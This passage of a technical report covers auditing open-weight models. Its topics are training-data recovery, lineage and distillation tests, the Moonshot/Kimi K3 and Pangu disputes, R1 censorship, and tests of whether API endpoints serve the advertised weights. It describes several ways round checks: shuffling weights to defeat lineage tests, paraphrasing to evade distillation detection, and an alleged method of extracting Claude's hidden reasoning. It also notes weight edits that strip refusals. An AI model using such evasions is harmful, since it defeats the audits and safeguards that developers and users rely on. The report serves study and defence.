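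The inferences from norms are less secure. One critic pointed out that a norm combines many influences, and that a better test would be to remove or change a token's vector and observe the effect. The explanation based on weight decay also depends on whether the model uses the same matrix for input and output, which anyone can check in the released files, and on how OpenAI applied weight decay, which only its training code would show. The analyst himself noted that if the models had never seen some of the Chinese phrases, weight decay should have given those phrases small norms, but their norms were among the largest.

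### Why absence is so hard to show

The phrases that the models failed to translate may also have been in the training data, perhaps too rarely for the models to learn them. Every method for recovering training data has this problem. According to Wu and colleagues, Alibaba trained its Qwen models on up to 36 trillion tokens. A novel of 100,000 tokens would be about one part in 360 million of that dataset, and training on it once may leave no detectable trace.

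Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim* is in Books3, a collection Meta used to train its Llama models. Yet Cooper and colleagues found that coverage of the book was below 0.4% for every model at every threshold. An auditor who did not know about Books3 could easily have concluded that Meta had not used the book.

An extraction may also fail because of the prompt, even when the model has memorised the text. For Llama 3.1 70B, coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* rose from about 12.5% with 50 tokens of context to nearly 80% with 800. An auditor who tried only the shorter prompt would have missed most of what the model had memorised, and a better method might find more.

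Researchers can therefore sometimes confirm from the weights that the training data included a particular book. They can also refute a claim that the book was excluded, but they cannot confirm such a claim unless the book appeared after the model's release. Estimates of the data mixture do not help much, because their average error of several percentage points is far too large to distinguish a small share from none. Nearly all of developers' most reassuring statements about data are claims of absence, such as that they excluded private messages, pirated books or dangerous instructions.

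### Whether the training objective can be recovered

For questions about alignment, the rewards used in training matter more than the training text. Barbero and colleagues recovered questions and answers from reinforcement learning, but not the rule used to score the answers. If a model outputs thousands of mathematics problems with numerical answers, its developer probably rewarded correct answers. But the recovered questions would look the same if the developer had also rewarded short answers or penalised certain phrases.

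Developers often train a model on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. If a model reproduced such pairs, outsiders would have more direct evidence of what its developer preferred. OLMo 2 was trained partly on such pairs, but Barbero and colleagues concentrated on its instruction examples.

Another approach, inverse reinforcement learning, works backwards from the model's behaviour to a reward that would explain it. The basic difficulty is that many different rewards can explain the same behaviour. For example, a reward of zero for everything makes every behaviour equally good, so it is consistent with whatever the model does.

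A researcher who has the model from both before and after reinforcement learning can do better, at least in theory. Developers often maximise the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model, with a constant β that sets the size of the penalty. If training reaches the best possible result, the reward r for an answer y to a prompt x satisfies

r(x, y) = β ln [π₁(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + c(x)

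where π₀ and π₁ are the probabilities of the answer before and after training, and c(x) is the same for every answer to that prompt. Rafailov and colleagues built the method of training on pairs of answers around this relation in 2023. Suppose training made one answer four times as likely and another half as likely. The first answer's reward was then higher by β ln 8, or about 2.1β. Anyone with both sets of weights can calculate the ratio for any answer they like.

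The assumptions rarely hold for a real release. Training usually stops before reaching the best possible result, β is unknown, and developers seldom publish the checkpoint from just before reinforcement learning. If a researcher uses the base model instead, the ratio also reflects what the model learned from instruction examples.

Inferring what a developer rewarded from how a model's outputs changed can lead to the wrong answer. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, which did not depend on whether an answer was correct, and its accuracy on MATH-500 still rose noticeably. They attribute this partly to the model learning the expected answer format, and partly to a side effect of the training algorithm that strengthens answers the model was already likely to give, including memorised ones. A researcher who compared the model before and after training would have seen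 correct answers become more probable and could have wrongly concluded that the developer had rewarded them.

Only correct rewards steadily improved the model's performance on newly generated arithmetic problems, which it could not have memorised. A researcher who knows which rewards to compare may therefore find a test on which models trained with them behave differently. To test an alignment claim, the researcher would need to find questions that a model rewarded for honesty and one rewarded for seeming honest answer differently. This could work only if the two rewards sometimes differed during training.

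## Tracing which model another was built or distilled from

A developer who says it built a model independently may mean that training started from random weights instead of another company's model, or that the training data contained no text generated by another company's model. Either claim can be true without the other. A company could train Llama's weights further on its own documents, or it could start from random weights and train on Claude's answers, which is distillation. The evidence about copied weights is much better than the evidence about distillation.

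Identifying a model's undisclosed parent can also help with a safety audit, because many methods for finding hidden behaviours compare a suspect model with the one it started from.

### Testing for shared weights

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents statistical tests for whether two models' weights share an origin. The null hypothesis, the assumption the test tries to reject, is that the two models started from separate random weights. Two models therefore count as independent even if they had the same training data or one learned from the other's outputs.

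To reject the null hypothesis, an auditor has to know how similar two independently trained models would look by chance. Retraining a large model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhu and colleagues use a symmetry of neural networks instead. Each feed-forward block contains thousands of hidden units, and reordering them changes the weight file but not the model's behaviour. Standard training draws every unit's starting weights in the same way and updates them by the same rule, so it was equally likely to produce the reordered file.

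The auditor can therefore shuffle the units of one model many times and compare each shuffled copy with the other model. If the two models are independent, the original order is no more special than any of the shuffles. With T shuffled copies, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of copies at least as similar as the original) / (T + 1)

If the original is more similar to the other model than all 99 shuffled copies are, p is 0.01, meaning independent models would give such a result one time in a hundred.

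A faster version pairs each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other. In a fine-tuned copy, unit 1 pairs with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on. In independent models, the pairing is in random order. If π(i) is the partner of unit i and there are h units, Spearman's rank correlation measures how well the order has survived:

r = 1 − 6 Σ (π(i) − i)² / (h(h² − 1))

A perfect match gives r = 1, while independent models give values near 0. Chance alone would produce a perfect match once in 120 tries with five units, and practically never with thousands. The method turns r into a p-value for each layer and then combines the p-values.

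Zhu and colleagues tested this on all 210 pairs of 21 public models with the Llama 7B architecture and identified all 69 related pairs. The table compares four of the models with Llama 2 7B. The third column shows how much their next-token probabilities differ from Llama 2's, on a logarithmic scale where a more negative number means a smaller difference.

| Model | Related to Llama 2 7B? | Difference in outputs | p-value from weights |
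|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | No | −11.10 | 0.60 |
| Amber | No | −10.69 | 0.36 |
| Code Llama 7B | Yes | −10.62 | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| Llemma 7B | Yes | −10.24 | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |

The two unrelated models behave more like Llama 2 than its descendants do, so similar outputs are poor evidence of ancestry. Comparing weights completely separates the descendants from the unrelated models.

Zhu and colleagues also checked that similar training does not cause false alarms. They trained two models with the same architecture on the same dataset, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. The p-values for this pair were spread widely, as they should be for independent models.

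### Fine-tuned, pruned and disguised copies

Long fine-tuning does not remove the evidence. The test still linked Llemma, a mathematics model, to Llama 2 after training on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number originally used to train Llama 2. It also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, came from Llama 2 70B.

But anyone can defeat this test by shuffling the hidden units after fine-tuning, which does not change how the model behaves. Because shuffling cannot make independently trained models look related, a very low p-value still refutes a claim of independent training. A high p-value does not confirm the claim, since the units may have been shuffled.

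Zhu and colleagues designed a second test to resist this trick. In many modern models, each hidden unit multiplies two values, a gate and an up-projection. Someone who reorders the units has to move both values together or the output will change. The test pairs the units of the two models by their gates, pairs them again by their up-projections, and checks whether the two pairings agree. In related models, the pairings agree even after the units are shuffled.

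This test's p-values aren't mathematically guaranteed to be exact, but on the 141 independent pairs they were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as true p-values would be. On every related pair, the p-value was practically zero. Zhu and colleagues also took a model fine-tuned from Llama 2 7B and replaced its feed-forward blocks, one at a time, with new blocks trained from scratch to imitate them. The test still detected the relationship every time.

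The test also works on models of different sizes. Meta had said that it made Llama 3.2 3B by pruning (removing parts of) Llama 3.1 8B. Zhu and colleagues compared every block of one model with every block of the other and identified which blocks Meta had probably kept. Within the first block, the units Meta kept seemed to come from throughout the original block.

Neither test shows which model came first. Each test gives the same result whether one model descends from the other or both descend from a third, so an auditor also needs release dates or other evidence.

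Shared weights may also be legitimate. Huang, Tong and Chen (2026), in *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models*, point out that many models that handle both images and text use the same public language model as a component. A fingerprint based on that component can make two separately developed products look like copies. They propose a fingerprint based on how much the model's text tokens attend to its image tokens, which depends more on each developer's own training.

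### The dispute over Huawei's Pangu

In July 2025, an anonymous group called HonestAGI published a paper on GitHub alleging that Huawei had "upcycled" Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B to build Pangu Pro MoE, using the smaller model's weights as the starting point for the larger one. Pangu Pro MoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which has many alternative feed-forward blocks, called experts, and uses only a few for each token.

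HonestAGI fingerprinted each model by calculating the standard deviation of the weights in each layer's attention matrices, which shows how widely the weights vary. The values from the first layer to the last formed a curve. The curves for Pangu and Qwen had an average correlation of 0.927.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the allegation, saying that it had not made Pangu by further training another manufacturer's model, that the architecture contained important innovations, and that its developers had followed the licences of the open-source code they used. Critics of the fingerprint replied on GitHub that the same calculation gave high correlations for pairs of models nobody suspected were related.

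The critics' objection is serious, because a correlation of 0.927 means little unless we know how strongly independent models usually correlate. A standard deviation reduces a matrix of millions of weights to one number. If weights tend to vary more in the later layers of most models, for example, the curves of unrelated models will rise together and correlate strongly. HonestAGI had no equivalent of the shuffled copies that Zhu and colleagues use to estimate what would occur by chance.

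Earlier researchers had rejected the plain distance between two models' weights as a sign that they were related, because related models were sometimes further apart than unrelated ones. Zhu and colleagues found that this distance reliably separated related from unrelated models once they calibrated it by comparing it with the distances for shuffled copies.

Because Huawei and Alibaba had both published their weights, outsiders could test Huawei's denial themselves instead of relying on HonestAGI's correlation. They could compare the hidden units in Pangu's experts with those in Qwen's feed-forward blocks. A p-value near zero would refute the denial. A large p-value would support the denial but not prove it, since a developer might have copied only the attention layers or changed the rest beyond recognition.

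### Detecting distillation after the fact

In distillation, only text passes from the teacher model to the student model, so a test for shared weights will correctly show that the two models' weights are independent. Auditors therefore have to look for signs of the teacher in the student's behaviour.

*Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (Shi, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for an auditor who has the student's weights but can only query the teacher through an API. Since the auditor does not have the training data, the method creates artificial inputs that the student classifies with confidence. It then runs them through the student and several candidate teachers, and picks the teacher whose outputs are closest to the student's. Shi and colleagues report large gains in accuracy over earlier methods.

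They tested it only on models that classify or generate images. For the classifiers, the method creates inputs using statistics that image networks commonly store in their layers but language models generally lack. In its basic form, it also assumes that the true teacher is on the list of candidates. If the student had no teacher, the method would still return the closest candidate, so an auditor who wanted a yes-or-no answer would have to set a threshold.

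Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, a preliminary study, tested language models and produced a p-value for one particular teacher and student. The teacher was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the suspects were versions of Llama-3.2-3B. The test relies on shadow models, which are models the auditor trains in order to see what distillation and its absence look like:

1. The auditor collects the teacher's written reasoning on 500 questions.
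2. The auditor trains 50 shadow models on the teacher's reasoning and 50 on reference answers to the same questions. Each model sees a random half of the questions.
3. For each question, the auditor measures how well every shadow model predicts the teacher's reasoning, which gives one range of scores for the distilled models and another for the independent ones.
4. The auditor scores the suspect in the same way, calculates how much more likely each score would be for a distilled model than for an independent one, and adds up the logarithms of these ratios.

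Adding up the scores across questions is essential. Scores on a single question barely separated the two groups (AUROC 0.67), but the totals over all 500 questions did not overlap. At a significance level of 0.02, the test flagged every distilled suspect and no independent ones.

With 50 independent shadow models, the test cannot give a p-value below about 0.02, because the suspect model can at best rank first among 51. An auditor would have to train about a million shadow models to reach a p-value of one in a million.

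Chen and Du also tried to evade the test by training suspects on paraphrases of the teacher's reasoning. With 20 shadow models of each kind and a significance level of 0.05, the test still flagged every suspect. However, their scores moved towards those of the independent models, and moved further when a different model had written the paraphrases.

The independent models in these experiments learned from reference answers, not from another model's reasoning. In practice, a suspected model might have learned to reason from a different teacher or from its developer's own earlier model. The experiments do not show whether the test would correctly find that such a model was not distilled from the teacher in question.

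Applying the method to a frontier model would be much harder. Kimi K3 is about 900 times as large as the suspects in these experiments, and an auditor would have to train dozens of models like it. The method also assumes that the shadow models are trained the same way as the suspect, but Moonshot AI has not published its training procedure in enough detail to copy. It further assumes that the 500 questions come from the suspect's own training data. The teacher's owner might find such questions in its logs, but an outsider with only the weights could not.

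### Fingerprints that a teacher plants in advance

A company that expects others to distil its model can prepare to test for this by watermarking the model's output with a secret key. In one established method, the key and the last few tokens determine a "green list" of tokens, which the model becomes slightly more likely to produce next. Because the list changes constantly, readers don't notice the watermark, but a student model trained on enough of this text also becomes slightly more likely to produce green tokens.

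Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, give a formula for testing a student. If the green list covers a share γ of the vocabulary, and the student gives green tokens an average probability of g over n pieces of text, then

p = exp(−2n(g − γ)²)

Suppose that γ is 50% and that the student gives green tokens an average probability of 52%. With 1,000 pieces of text, p is 0.45, which is no evidence, but with 10,000 it is about 0.0003. A tester who has the student's weights can measure more precisely, because they can read the probabilities directly instead of estimating them from samples of the student's output.

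Unlike the shadow models, this test requires no assumptions about how the student was trained. The company chose the key at random, so a student that was never trained on the company's text should not systematically favour green tokens.

However, a stronger fingerprint makes the teacher's answers worse. Xu and colleagues reduce this effect by applying the push mainly to tokens that a stand-in for the student already rates as likely, since a student learns these most easily. On grade-school mathematics problems, their method lowered the p-value from 0.09 to 0.01 at equal teacher accuracy. This is a clear improvement, but an accuser would want much stronger evidence.

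Only someone with the key can run the test, and it works only for text the teacher generated after the company added the fingerprint. A positive result also doesn't show how the text reached the student, because people post chatbot answers online, where any developer's web crawler may collect them.

### The Kimi K3 dispute

On 22 July 2026, a week after Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, White House science and technology adviser Michael Kratsios accused the company of large-scale distillation of American models. He alleged that Moonshot had targeted Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most powerful model, but did not present evidence that Fable's outputs had gone into K3 (Chow, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, 2026). The US government also accused Moonshot of obtaining restricted Nvidia chips abroad. China rejected the claims and said its AI industry had progressed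 independently (The News International, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*, 2026).

Outsiders probably could not examine K3's weights when the US made its accusation. The News International's *US accuses China's Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic Fable* (2026), published that day, reports that K3 was expected to become public by 27 July.

Moonshot employee Randy Xian replied on X that Fable had become public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July, and joked that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. His post, quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026), was not a company statement.

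The dates are a weaker defence than the joke suggests. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, its first Mythos-class model for the public*, reported the launch on 9 June, five weeks before K3's. Xian may have been counting from a later date, when access widened. A developer can also distil from another model by adding its outputs in the last stage of training, without training a whole model from the beginning. The short interval makes it less likely that Fable contributed much to K3, but it has no bearing on whether Moonshot used older Claude models.

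Chow reports that outside researchers disagreed about whether the timing left room for distillation. Shen reports that several experts called the accusations "political" or "reckless", noting the lack of evidence and arguing that nobody holds copyright in a model's outputs. The copyright argument concerns whether distillation counts as theft, not whether Moonshot distilled another model.

In September 2026, Anthropic published evidence from its own records in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*. The company attributes more than 23 million exchanges with Claude between May and July to Moonshot. It alleges that Moonshot forwarded some of its own customers' requests to Claude and saved at least part of the exchanges. It also alleges that Moonshot extracted Claude's reasoning to train its models. Claude's API returns a coded reference in place of the raw reasoning, and Moonshot allegedly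 saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into text.

This supports part of the White House's accusation but not the part about Fable. In its account of Moonshot, Anthropic names Opus, an older and weaker line of Claude models, and does not mention K3. It does name three versions of Alibaba's Qwen that it says learned from Claude. The only attempt on Fable it describes is by another Chinese company, Zhipu, which it says gave up.

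Anthropic has not published the underlying logs, so outsiders have to trust its attribution of the accounts to Moonshot. It also competes with the companies it accuses. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) therefore reported the findings as allegations. Even complete logs would mainly record Claude's inputs and outputs, not which outputs Moonshot later used in training.

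K3's weights could help fill that gap. If K3, prompted with only its template markers, produced a long, distinctive passage that matched an unpublished answer in Anthropic's logs, the match would be very unlikely to be a coincidence. But outsiders do not have the logs, so they would need Anthropic's help to recognise such a match. Failing to find one would not clear Moonshot, since models memorise only a small part of their training text.

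A planted fingerprint would be a better test, but Anthropic does not list one among its defences. It describes blocking suspicious accounts and requests, summarising Claude's reasoning, and preventing new API accounts from editing the text that comes before that reasoning.

Tests on the weights cannot settle other parts of the dispute. If K3 did learn from Claude's answers, the weights would not show whether Moonshot collected those answers through fraudulent accounts, bought them from a reseller or found them on public websites. The weights also do not show whose chips K3 was trained on.

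Researchers also cannot tell from the weights how much of K3's ability came from Claude. Anthropic says its own research found that distillation can bring significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but that finding is about distillation in general. Measuring the effect on K3 would require retraining it without Claude's answers and comparing the two models, and only Moonshot has the data and code to do that.

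## Comparing released weights with the service users reach

Most people use large models through an app, a website or an API, and trust the company behind it to serve the model it names. A test of the weights is good evidence about the service only if the service runs those weights and adds nothing that changes the result.

### Layers between the weights and the user

A provider can change what users see at several points without touching the published file.

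| Layer | What it does | What a test of the downloaded file misses |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Gives the model standing instructions | The effect of the provider's own wording |
| Filters | Block or replace some requests and answers | Every refusal that comes from a filter |
| Tools | Let the model search, run code or read files | Harm or help that depends on those tools |
| Routing | Chooses which model answers a request | Answers from any other model |
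| Numerical precision | Rounds the weights to save memory | Errors that the provider's rounding introduces |
| Silent updates | Change any of these layers without notice | Everything that has changed since the test |

Testers can imitate some of these layers by writing a system prompt, connecting tools, or rounding the weights to four bits, which leaves 16 possible values for each stored number. They can then see how the model's behaviour changes, but they usually don't know which prompt, tools and rounding the provider uses. Filters and routing are harder to imitate because they often depend on private rules and unreleased models.

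A local test leaves out the provider's filters, so it can make a service look worse than it is. It can also miss harm that the service could cause. If a model suggests a destructive command in a local test, the command does no damage, but a service that lets the model run commands may carry it out.

### Censorship in DeepSeek-R1

After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, users reported that it would not answer questions about subjects that are politically sensitive in China. The cause could have been the weights or a filter on DeepSeek's servers. A local copy bypasses the company's filters, so if it also refuses, the refusal comes from the weights. If it answers a question that the website blocks, something else in the service is probably responsible.

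Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) report in *R1dacted* that R1's censorship persists when people run the model privately, so it is in the weights. They drew up 96 sensitive topics using 1,965 articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet, then collected questions on these topics from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o. They dropped any question that at least one of three American models flagged as unsafe, because most models refuse dangerous requests whether or not they censor political topics. They put the remaining questions to R1 and kept the 10,030 that it censored.

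R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but it skipped the reasoning on these prompts. It gave a stock answer favourable to China in 97.3% of cases and refused outright in the other 2.7%.

Naseh and colleagues selected the 10,030 prompts for being censored, so the prompts can't be used to measure how often R1 censors questions. To measure that rate, they had GPT-4.1 write 30 new questions on each of the 96 topics. R1 censored more than 90% of the questions on 86 topics, including all 30 questions on 66 of those topics. A few topics had lower rates, such as the Great Leap Forward at 67%.

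The researchers also translated the 10,030 prompts and found that R1 censored 99.6% of them in Chinese, 81.3% in Korean and 61.2% in Farsi. They suggest that DeepSeek's training may have put less emphasis on some languages. Part of the drop could also come from how the prompts were selected, since R1 might answer a borderline question on a second try in any language, even if it happened to censor it in English.

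Auditors could easily have missed the censorship by testing the wrong task or the wrong model. When Naseh and colleagues asked R1 to summarise or translate texts on the same subjects, they saw no censorship. The six smaller models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 censored at most 0.3% of the prompts. These models have "R1" in their names, so someone who ran one on a home computer might have wrongly concluded that R1's censorship existed only on the server.

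DeepSeek-V3, the general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training, censored far less than R1. It gave stock answers to 12.92% of the 10,030 prompts and refused 0.48%. The comparison favours V3 because the prompts were ones R1 had censored. But R1 also censored most of the newly written questions, so the selection probably explains only a small part of the gap. Naseh and colleagues ran V3 through Microsoft's Azure service, so anything Azure added may also have affected V3's rates.

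Alibaba's QwQ-32B is the clearest example of censorship outside the released weights. The local model clearly refused only 13 of the 10,030 prompts. Naseh and colleagues found the official web version much stricter, though they give no refusal rate for it. They could not tell what caused the difference, which could be a filter, a system prompt or a different model.

Once researchers know that a behaviour is in the weights, they can study it with methods such as steering, but they cannot tell from the weights how it got there. Naseh and colleagues think that DeepSeek's training choices are the likely source of its model's censorship, and they showed that a few examples can be enough to produce such behaviour. When they added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 ordinary training examples, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model gave censored answers to 191 of 200 other questions about Taiwan.

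### The Llama 4 leaderboard entry

In April 2025, Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick and advertised the model's second-place rank on LMArena, where it had a score of 1417. Visitors to this public leaderboard see two anonymous answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one.

This score came from a different model from the one people could download. Meta described it in the announcement as an experimental chat version and, according to a note, had optimised it for conversation. Users noticed that its answers were longer and had more emojis than the released model's. LMArena said Meta should have made the difference clearer. It published more than 2,000 of the contests and changed its rules, then added the released version, which ranked 32nd.

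Meta had disclosed that the version was experimental, so its announcement was not simply false. But readers who assumed the score applied to the downloadable model would have been badly misled. The released weights made this error easy to correct, because anyone could compare the two models' answers and LMArena could run the public version under the same conditions. Outsiders could not examine the experimental version in the same way because Meta had not released its weights.

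### How services under one name differ

Many companies host the same open-weight model, and customers may assume they all sell the same service. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, studied this market in the last three months of 2025. They used request logs, price lists and tests from AI Ping, a service that directs customers' requests to different hosts. AI Ping listed 29 hosts, 23 of which offered DeepSeek-V3/R1.

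Hosts' prices tended to stay close to the developer's, but speed, reliability, maximum input length and error handling varied much more. For DeepSeek-V3.2, choosing among hosts raised average output speed by about 90% compared with DeepSeek's own service. For Qwen3-32B, choosing among hosts cut costs by 37.8%. AI Ping's own team wrote the study, so they have an interest in showing that choosing among hosts is worthwhile.

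The study did not test whether the hosts ran the same weights. But differences in how hosts serve a model can affect safety even when the weights match. For example, if a host cuts off the start of a long conversation to fit a short input limit, the model may lose the instructions that restricted its behavior. Older versions also stayed in use after newer ones came out, so a safety test of the latest release may not cover the model a customer is using.

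A provider can also change a service without changing its name. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) calls such a change a silent update if it materially affects what users see and the provider does not disclose it. The paper scored nine developers with public APIs on how well they document changes after release. The average score was 16.4 out of 37. OpenAI scored highest with 23, DeepSeek scored 15, and Meta scored lowest with 8.

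All nine developers offered dated or numbered model names, but only two published a list showing which version each general name currently pointed to. DeepSeek has offered the name "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 and has moved it to newer models several times. DeepSeek recorded at least one of these moves in its changelog, but a customer who kept using the name would have got a different model without changing anything.

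Abraham and Bucknall scored nine companies on what they make public. Seven published numerical safety results, but none of the nine gave outsiders a way to trace an answer from the API back to the safety evaluation of the exact version that produced it. Because the study covered only public information, it did not measure how often companies update their models without announcing it.

Testers can compare a service with the released weights every month, but they will not notice a change to a filter that their test prompts never trigger.

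### Testing an endpoint against the weights

An endpoint is the address to which customers send requests. An auditor can check whether an endpoint serves the advertised model by sending it prompts and comparing its answers with those the released weights produce. The answers will not match word for word, because models choose tokens partly at random, so the auditor has to compare probabilities across many answers and set an acceptable false-alarm rate in advance.

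Checking whether a service runs the released weights is difficult because honest providers run the same model with different settings. *CertClaim* (Lu, Yang et al., 2026) tried six published tests on honest services that ran Qwen3.5-27B in nine legitimate configurations. Every test wrongly rejected some of these services, and three rejected every service that had turned off the model's written reasoning.

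If a test compares a service with only one configuration, a larger sample makes a false accusation more likely, because the test detects innocent differences more reliably. When Lu and colleagues ran this kind of test on their own measurements, they falsely accused 68.6% of the honest services. The rate fell to 1.4% when they compared each service with all nine configurations.

Auditors cannot simply ignore small differences. Lu and colleagues found that three honest configurations changed the model's behaviour on coding tasks more than three changes to the weights did. One of these weight changes removed the model's refusals, so a host could serve a version that complies with harmful requests, and an auditor who observed it only on coding tasks would hardly see a difference. Lu and colleagues detected all three changes by combining several kinds of evidence and checking whether any single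 permitted configuration could explain all of it. The auditor must first decide which configurations to permit. In their tests, Lu and colleagues treated an 8-bit version as honest but not the developer's own 4-bit version.

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test for a provider that sends only some requests to a cheaper model. The auditor runs the claimed model's weights on each answer and measures how surprising the text is. The surprisal of a token is −ln q, where q is the probability that the model gave it. A token with a probability of 1% has a surprisal of about 4.6. The score for a whole answer is

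z = (total surprisal − expected surprisal) / standard deviation

Suppose an answer has a total surprisal of 51, and the claimed model's expected total is 30 with a standard deviation of 6. Then z is 3.5, which is unusually high for text the model wrote.

The test has three further steps:

1. The auditor adjusts the temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's choices are, until the scores for the whole batch average about zero. This removes most of the effect of an honest provider's settings, which shift all the answers together.
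2. The auditor counts the answers that still score above 3.
3. The auditor compares this count with a threshold. To set it, the auditor generates answers locally under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and picks a count that honest batches exceed at most 5% of the time under each one.

Mei and colleagues measured false-alarm rates of at most 6.9% on 26 real endpoints that they classed as honest. They then simulated dishonest providers by mixing real answers from a substitute model into answers from the claimed one. The table shows how often the test flagged an endpoint when the substitute wrote 10% of the answers. Short answers had at most 30 tokens and long ones up to 400.

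| Claimed model | Substitute | Answers | 200 requests | 400 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Short | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, outside host | Short | 33% | 62% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, outside host | Long | 69% | 93% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, developer's platform | Long | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 4 26B | Short | 89% | 100% |
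| Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 4 26B | Long | 100% | 100% |

With 200 requests, the test had at least a 69% chance of detecting the substitution in 13 of the 16 combinations Mei and colleagues tried. A 200-request audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges and took two to eight minutes on one graphics processor. Two earlier tests did not detect substitution at this rate after they were calibrated to tolerate the same range of legitimate settings.

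The test works best when the substitute comes from a different model family. It was less effective at detecting the previous release of the same model. On long answers, it almost never detected one deployment of that release, even when the release generated a quarter of them.

The method needs the weights because many APIs return probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens at each step. When Mei and colleagues used only these probabilities, the detection rate for long Qwen answers from the outside host fell from 69% to 8%.

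A flag does not prove fraud. One provider openly adds its own system prompt to Qwen3.8-27B, and the test flagged its endpoint in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. An endpoint can also pass even if the provider uses a substitute model for some requests. With 200 requests, the auditor needs at least six to nine unusual answers to flag an endpoint, depending on the model and the length of the answers. If the provider replaced only 1% of answers, typically about two of the 200 would come from the substitute, which is too few. This calculation assumes that the provider picks requests at random. If it substitutes only for certain customers, an auditor who doesn't look like one of them may see no substituted answers.

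### The alleged relaying of requests to Claude

In a September 2026 report, Anthropic accuses two Chinese developers of selective substitution, using Claude rather than a cheap model as the substitute. Anthropic says Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests to Claude in one ten-day period through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Moonshot's customers were allegedly shown Claude's answers as Kimi's.

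Anthropic says DeepSeek did the same to a narrower group of customers. DeepSeek allegedly searched incoming requests for signs that a customer was using an outside coding tool, such as Claude Code or OpenCode, and forwarded requests from some of those customers. Anthropic says DeepSeek, like Moonshot, also trained on the exchanges, which connects this allegation to the dispute over Kimi K3.

The forwarded requests contained private material, including passwords that still worked and internal documents from Chinese companies. Anthropic says it does not know whether Moonshot told its customers. Anthropic is the only source for these figures.

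Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg on the allegation, and DeepSeek did not answer a request for comment that Bloomberg sent outside office hours, according to *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026), a report on a Taiwanese news site.

China's internet regulator then opened an inquiry into DeepSeek and Moonshot over user data that may have reached Anthropic, according to people with knowledge of the matter cited in The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*. Stan (2026), in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*, adds that the regulator summoned all seven companies in Anthropic's report and questioned staff at Moonshot and DeepSeek. As of 22 September, it had not decided on a penalty, and neither company had commented publicly. The regulator took the allegation seriously, but that does not show it is true.

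Outsiders could test part of the allegation with the released weights. A customer who had saved Kimi's answers from that period could measure how likely the Kimi version that supposedly wrote them was to produce that text. Claude's answers should be easier to spot because Claude belongs to a different model family, but if Moonshot trained that Kimi version on Claude's answers, the two models may write more alike. A hidden system prompt could also make genuine Kimi answers look unlikely to be Kimi's. Even a clear mismatch would show only that Kimi probably did not write the text, not that Claude did.

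An auditor of DeepSeek would have to send requests through the coding tools that Anthropic names, since ordinary requests supposedly went to DeepSeek's own model. DeepSeek may also have stopped forwarding requests by now, in which case a new audit would find nothing.

If the allegation is true, anyone who tested Kimi or DeepSeek through the companies' own services during those months may have partly measured Claude. Tests on downloaded weights do not have this problem.

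### From model-level to deployment-level alignment

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, make a more general argument about the gap between a model and a service. They write the behaviour of a deployed system as

B = f(M, S, C)

where M is the model's weights, S is everything built around the model, such as prompts, memory and tools, and C is the setting, including who uses the system and who oversees it. Someone who knows only M cannot work out B unless S and C are fixed or make no difference.

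Two medical services could run the same weights but respond differently when a doctor asks about a drug interaction. One could pass the question straight to the model and return its first answer. The other could make the model ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. The second service would be safer in this respect, but no test of the weights alone could reveal the difference.

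Vishwarupe and colleagues also examined what 16 well-known benchmarks measure. None of them measured whether a model's answer helps the user check it, for example by pointing out what is uncertain. This is a gap in the benchmarks and doesn't show that the models do this poorly.

They then tried four sets of instructions on three leading models and collected 180 conversations. One set, which told the model to help users verify its answers, raised one model's score for doing so to the maximum but had no measurable effect on another's. Developers therefore cannot assume a safeguard that works with one model will work with another.

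The central argument is sound, as the R1 and QwQ results illustrate. A tester who ran QwQ locally would have drawn correct conclusions about the weights that did not hold for the website. But the experiment with instructions shows that the model also matters, because the same instructions affected different models differently. Evaluating a deployment therefore requires tests of the weights, but those tests are not enough on their own.

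Open weights also weaken the argument in practice, because researchers can build their own prompts and tools around the model and measure how much its behaviour varies between setups. If a model leaks private data under each of fifty different system prompts, a provider needs a good reason to believe that its own prompt will prevent this. If the result changes from prompt to prompt, the researchers know they have to test the actual service.

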